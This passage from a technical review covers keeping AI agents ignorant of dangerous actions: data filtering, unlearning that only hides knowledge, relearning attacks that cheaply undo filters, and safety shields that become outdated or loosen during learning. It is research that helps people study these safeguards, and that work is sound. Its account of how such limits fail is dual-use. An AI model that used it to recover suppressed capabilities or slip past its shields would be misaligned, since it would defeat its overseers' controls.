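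Other results were weaker. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models did better than chance but poorly. Their estimates of coins' biases weren't very accurate, but they differed in the right direction. The researchers could tell from a trained GPT-3.5 model's answers whether its coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time in 22 of 24 cases. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have combined evidence from many examples.

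GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. But the researchers had built their training data around a few hidden facts, and evidence in ordinary text is usually much thinner.

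In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could use facts from its training to explain new observations. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then put sample replies into the conversation as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name. After seeing replies in German, GPT-4o gave the name of the German-speaking chatbot at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% before it saw any. It couldn't reliably identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini couldn't identify any.

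The descriptions also made later training faster for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o mini showed no clear benefit. One of the chatbots used words that begin with vowels. After GPT-4o had read the descriptions, Imran and colleagues trained it on replies with more and more of these words. The words made up half of its own replies after four rounds, compared with seven for a copy that had never read the descriptions. A hoist agent that had read the manual might likewise need fewer lifts to master a setting once someone unlocked it.

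*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises other experiments from 2025 in which models described behaviour they had learned only from examples. One model trained on insecure code could report that the code it wrote was insecure.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Removing most of the text about a subject, rather than only a few key facts, can keep a model ignorant for much longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They tested for that knowledge with questions about less dangerous facts from the same field. Their strictest filter removed documents that contained several terms from a list, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in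 a shorter final stage.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the biology questions, they scored at chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the answers, perhaps because some questions contain clues.

Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant scientific text, or about 300 million tokens. Models whose knowledge was suppressed after training withstood less than a tenth as much.

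O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another language model and, with each one, supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models, which lacked this knowledge without the abstracts, then did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this success. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

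These results are compatible with *Connecting the Dots*. Treutlein and colleagues left in the training data thousands of measurements that together pointed to the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also removed most of the related text. They suspect filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents.

Even after thorough filtering, a model can generalise from the data that remains. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Some of the models were trained on data with all viral proteins removed. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The estimate is rough, with an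 error range of 13% to 60%. The filtered models' improvement had to come from non-viral proteins, some of which are related to viral ones.

Filters can also miss small pieces of text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases in its English training documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give this as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, and one filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

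Simple classifiers that read these models' internal signals could still separate medical text from other text almost as well as with an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford could therefore train the models to refuse medical questions.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

An agent that fails a test may lack the knowledge or have it and not use it. One way to tell is to train the agent on the material it seems to be missing and count the steps it needs to learn it. If it learns much faster than an agent that never had the knowledge, it probably still had some of that knowledge.

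In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned a set of rules and then learned to stop using some of them. They relearned most of those rules much faster than an untrained network could. After very long training without the rules, this advantage disappeared. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), some models that appeared to have forgotten their data were shown only five examples again and recovered sooner than models trained without it.

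Some facts are quick to learn from scratch, so a comparison is essential, and *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends using a matching model that was never taught the facts. In its experiments, models that still contained the facts but had learned not to reveal them passed every test of outward behaviour. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that seemed to be gone returned within one to three training steps, and a probe of the model's internal signals could detect it before it returned.

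Another problem with counting steps is that the training may teach the facts again. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied three methods for removing knowledge to a language model, then retrained it on 628 of the targeted facts and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the test facts returned to at least 88% of its earlier level, so the methods had hidden most of this knowledge without removing it.

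The same test could work for actuators. Suppose an agent once knew the failure points of ten unrelated hoists but no longer gives them when asked. Researchers could retrain it on eight and ask about the other two. If it answers correctly more often than an agent that never knew them, it still had the information before the retraining.

Relearning speed also depends on how a network represents what it knows. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of a model's weights, which left its outputs unchanged but altered how fast it learned. After this change, the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* relearned its training material about as well as the unfiltered one in the same number of steps. They also built a simple model that had no information about the right answers but could learn them in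 one step. Relearning speed therefore doesn't prove whether a model already had the knowledge.

Even real ignorance may be cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that, given suitable training data, the computing needed to undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, since the datasets and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to produce.

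### Agents that start with a pretrained model

An agent built on a broadly pretrained model may know what an actuator does before its first trial. Rathi and Radford write that large-scale pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". Such an agent operating a hoist could know from its training text that hoists drop their loads under too much strain. It probably wouldn't know that this hoist fails at setting 9, but it might need only a few readings or a page of the manual to find out. Blocking settings 9 and 10 from the first lift would not remove what it had already learned.

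## Do the limits hold when the agent's body, surroundings or task changes?

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that an action always has the same chance of each outcome. But motors wear out, surfaces get slippery and operators give agents new tasks. An agent may then forget a limit while it learns something else, or keep to a limit that is no longer right. Some limits also loosen by design as the agent gathers data.

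An environment is non-stationary if its transition probabilities, rewards or costs change over time. Continual reinforcement learning deals with agents that keep adapting to such changes. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines it as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. One of its main difficulties is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge during new training.

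### A hoist with a worn cable

Suppose the hoist does light work at setting 4 for several months, and wear lowers the safety margin at every setting by 2. The margin is now 6 minus the setting, so settings 7 and 8 drop the load. Three safeguards that were correct when the cable was new would now be wrong. A cost critic would still predict no harm at 8, because every earlier lift at that setting succeeded. A shield built for the new hoist would block only 9 and 10, and a safe set certified from the old readings would still include 7 and 8.

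Methods that expand a safe set usually assume that safe decisions stay safe, as *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) points out. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, lowers each safety estimate by an extra amount at every time step to allow for the largest possible change in the system.

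If wear is known to lower the hoist agent's margin by at most 0.01 per lift, a margin reading of 1 at setting 7 certifies that setting for about 100 lifts, after which the agent needs a new reading. The safe set can shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops.

With high probability, TVSafeOpt never certifies an unsafe decision, but this guarantee requires a correct bound on the speed of change. If a strand snapped and reduced the hoist's margin by 2 units at once, the change would exceed a bound of 0.01. If the agent had to allow for such a loss on any lift, it could never go above setting 6, even with a new cable.

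Proofs for CMDPs have a similar problem. According to *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022), earlier analyses of constraint violations relied on the dynamics being the same in every episode. Its own method requires the total change in the environment to be known in advance. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) also covers the case where this total is unknown, using a method that restarts the learner.

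### Robots that lose and regain limbs

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether agents can adapt to a changed body or task without breaking a limit that stays the same. In their formal definition, an agent that is learning a new task should earn as much reward as it can while meeting two conditions:

J_r^κ(π) ≥ J_r^κ(π_κ) − ε and J_c^κ(π) ≤ d_κ.

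Here π_κ is the best policy for task κ, and ε is how much forgetting the designers will tolerate. The first condition applies to every earlier task, and the second also applies to the current one.

They used three simulated robots:

- **Cheetah:** a two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward but has a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it loses a leg or gets one back.
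- **Ant:** a four-legged robot with a speed limit of about 2.6 metres per second, which loses and regains its two front or two back legs.
- **Arm:** a robot arm that has to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again. It spends 2 million steps on each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the angle at which the mug is tipped.

When the cheetah loses a leg, the agent can still send commands to the missing joints, but those commands have no effect. The agent therefore has to relearn what its actuators do.

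The researchers compared eight algorithms, with five random seeds each. PPO, a standard method, ignores costs. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID all limit expected cost. Experience replay mixes data from earlier tasks into training. PPO+EWC adds elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks through the penalty

Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²,

where θ_i* is the value of weight i at the end of an earlier task and F_i measures how strongly the agent's choices depended on it. If λ is 1, changing a weight by 0.1 costs 0.05 when F is 10, but only 0.0005 when F is 0.1.

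The researchers developed the last two methods themselves. Safe EWC adds EWC to PPO and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) doesn't change the reward but gives less protection to weights that led to harm, by dividing each step's contribution to F by one plus the step's cost.

### Remembering the task and keeping the limit

The table gives the results for the cheetah and the arm. Normalised forgetting is the reward an agent has lost when it returns to a task, as a share of what it gained by learning that task. Experience replay ran out of memory on the ant and the arm.

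| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: total cost | Arm: success | Arm: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 12% | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – |
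| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

On the cheetah, CPO cut the cost by 93% compared with PPO but forgot the most. CPPO-PID also limits cost but forgot no more than PPO, so limiting cost doesn't always cause forgetting. CPO also builds on a different learning method from the others, which may explain part of the gap.

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on the cheetah and forgot little, but its cost varied so widely (a standard deviation of 452) that its lead over CPO could be chance. The result on the ant is more convincing. Safe EWC's cost was 312, compared with 801 for the next best method, CPPO-PID, and it earned about as much reward as the other methods that limit cost.

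On the arm, Safe EWC kept the cost low but succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost but almost never completed a task. Low forgetting means little for agents like these because they had learned very little.

Remembering a task better didn't make agents safer. On the ant, adding EWC to PPO raised the safety cost from 9,181 to 11,062, because the agent got better at running fast. CF-EWC did no better. It gives steps that break the speed limit half as much protection as safe steps, but its agent still gets no reward for staying under the limit.

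Coursey and colleagues also tried adding Safe EWC's cost penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The reported results matched those of PPO+EWC to the last digit, probably because a recorded cost is a fixed number, so the network can't reduce it by adjusting its weights.

### Violations when the task changes

CPO had a burst of violations when the arm first switched from the faucet task to the button task, and another when the button task returned. The rule about the mug hadn't changed, and Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

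Forgetting may not explain the first burst, because the agent had never reached for the button before and may not yet have learned to do so without hitting the mug. The second burst is better evidence of forgetting, because by then the agent had practised the button task for 2 million steps. Safe EWC had no such bursts, but that may be partly because its arm seldom completed its task and so had fewer chances to knock over the mug.

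The forgetting scores measure lost reward or success but not increases in safety violations, so an agent could score well and still break the speed limit each time its leg was restored. Coursey and colleagues found that violations rose at the start of a task for all the methods whose violations during training they compared, including Safe EWC.

Two assumptions in their experiments helped the agents. The constraints were soft, so an agent could break them as long as it kept the average cost down. If tipping the mug even once were unacceptable, the first burst would be a failure. The agents were also told when the task changed, which an agent with a slowly wearing cable would not be. EWC needs that signal to store the old weights at the right moment.

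### Updating a limit as conditions change

An agent can keep a limit up to date by working out from recent data how the system now behaves. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed a shield for robots whose friction or gravity can change without warning. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

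b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

where the functions g are neural networks trained in advance. Only the weights b need to change when the system does, and the shield recalculates them from recent steps without retraining the policy.

For the hoist, one function could be the constant 1 and the other the setting. The worn hoist gives readings of 2 at setting 4 and 1 at setting 5, which fit the rule "6 minus the setting". The shield would then block settings 7 and 8 before the agent dropped a load at either.

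The shield adds a margin based on its recent errors. With 99 past errors and a 5% tolerance, the margin is the 95th smallest error. In simulated tests, the method balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives, even under conditions absent from training. It still relies on the pretrained functions being able to describe the change.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests limits that tighten before conditions get worse. The agent drives a simulated car onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change. The system predicts these conditions and requires larger gaps when it expects them to worsen. It also spreads the remaining safety budget over the remaining steps. A budget of 10 with 100 steps left allows 0.1 per step, or less if the predicted conditions are risky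 or conditions are changing faster than the agent can adapt.

| Limit | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The fixed limit prevented 97% of the violations, so an outdated limit can still be far better than none. The adaptive limit prevented about two thirds of the remaining violations but reduced the reward by 8%. However, the system read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, and a real car would have to estimate them.

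In a related experiment, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) measured the violation rate over the 1,000 steps after each change in conditions. Tightening the limits reduced it from 6.9% to 4.4%. But conditions changed every second step on average, so each period contained hundreds of changes, and the result doesn't show how well an agent recovers from a single one.

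### Shields that allow more as they learn

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from samples instead of a known model. A simulator generates outcomes for every action in every state, and the method calculates an interval for each outcome's probability. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these intervals.

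Suppose the simulator tests every setting of the new hoist equally often, and the shield must keep the risk of a dropped load at or below 5% per lift. In the tests, settings 1 to 8 never fail and settings 9 and 10 always fail. If a setting has no failures in n tests, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure risk is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

| Tests per setting | Highest plausible risk at settings 1 to 8 | What the shield allows |
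|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | Nothing meets the limit |
| 50 | 7.1% | Nothing meets the limit |
| 100 | 3.6% | Setting 8, with setting 10 on up to 1.4% of lifts |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | Setting 8, with setting 10 on up to 4.6% of lifts |

The hoist is the same in each row. The agent gets more freedom because the shield no longer has to reserve as much of the 5% in case setting 8 is dangerous. With perfect knowledge, the agent could use setting 10 for 5% of its lifts. A minimally restrictive shield must allow this, because it blocks only what would break the limit.

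Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the shield allows meets the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities. They also proved that the best allowed policy comes close to the best safe policy as the intervals narrow. Heck and colleagues proved that a shield can't always enforce a nonzero limit without blocking policies that meet it. The new shield avoids this problem by making the agent commit to its risk in advance.

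In the two-room example, the agent can assign a risk of 100% to room A and 0% to room B, which meets the limit of 50% on average. The shield then allows the fatal action only in room A. Taking it in both rooms would raise the average to 100%, so the shield would not allow that.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level, and as the samples increased, rewards approached those of a shield with a fully known model. Shields that used single best estimates of the probabilities often broke the limit when data were scarce. Each measurement covered only 15 episodes, so the proofs support the method more strongly than the measured safety rates do.

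This method also needs samples of the dangerous actions. Collecting them is harmless in a simulator, but testing setting 10 on a real hoist 100 times would drop 100 loads. The resulting model also describes forbidden actions in as much detail as permitted ones.

### Learning the shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's experience to improve the shield. The method starts with the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. It recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes, usually from the worst probabilities that still fit the data. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, this cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield would allow it.

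A cautious shield can get stuck because it blocks actions it has too little data about, which prevents the agent from collecting more. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random. When they confined these random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions after the shield had found an acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, this kept it from finding better routes.

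Ignoring the shield causes direct harm, as with ε-greedy exploration. A hoist agent that ignored its shield would drop about ten loads in 1,000 lifts, and it would learn what settings 9 and 10 do.

The adaptive shield's benefit varied between environments. In one, an agent earns reward by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Its final policy was unsafe in 3.9% of episodes with the adaptive shield and in 99.2% without a shield. The adaptive shield also earned less than half the reward of a shield given the true probabilities. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes with the adaptive shield and in 7.3% without one. The shield estimated that a familiar but imperfect route was safer than routes with little data, and kept the agent on it.

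More frequent updates don't reliably help. In a task where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 9.7%.

"Adaptive" here means the shield learns about a fixed environment. Brorholt and colleagues assume the probabilities never change, and so do Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. If an estimate gives equal weight to every lift, then after 1,000 safe lifts at setting 8, the load would have to fall 53 times before the estimated risk passed 5%, so the shield could miss a worn cable for some time.

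### Why forgetting is not the same as staying narrow

The remedies for forgotten limits and outdated limits conflict. EWC protects old habits, so it could keep an agent following a limit of 8 after cable wear has lowered the safe setting to 6. Discarding old data would help the agent notice the wear, but might also erase its only records of a dropped load. An agent can't choose well between these remedies unless it can tell whether its learned rule or the hoist has changed.

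A shield outside the learner avoids the first problem, because the learner can't forget it. The shield can still become outdated, and one that learns from data allows more actions as it learns, even when everything works as intended. The agent can then try those actions. For a designer who wants the agent to stay ignorant of its actuators, this loosening is the most predictable of the three failures.

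Forgetting doesn't necessarily make an agent's knowledge narrower again, because an agent can lose performance without losing the underlying knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new biographies that resembled only the second set. The model's recall of the first set collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new biographies continued, although the model never saw the first set again. The new training had pushed all the stored facts in a common direction, which hid them without erasing them, and further training reversed most of the shift.

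A slower, permanent loss followed. When the new biographies resembled both old sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start. Whether the agent can recover forgotten knowledge therefore depends partly on what it learns next.

The same may be true of robots, but Coursey and colleagues' scores measure how well an agent performs when it returns to a task, not whether it still stores the old skill. A CPO agent that runs badly after its leg is restored may still retain much of what it learned about using that leg.

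Forgetting also affects skills and knowledge of limits alike. A hoist agent that spends months on light work could forget how to use setting 8 well, or forget that setting 9 drops the load.
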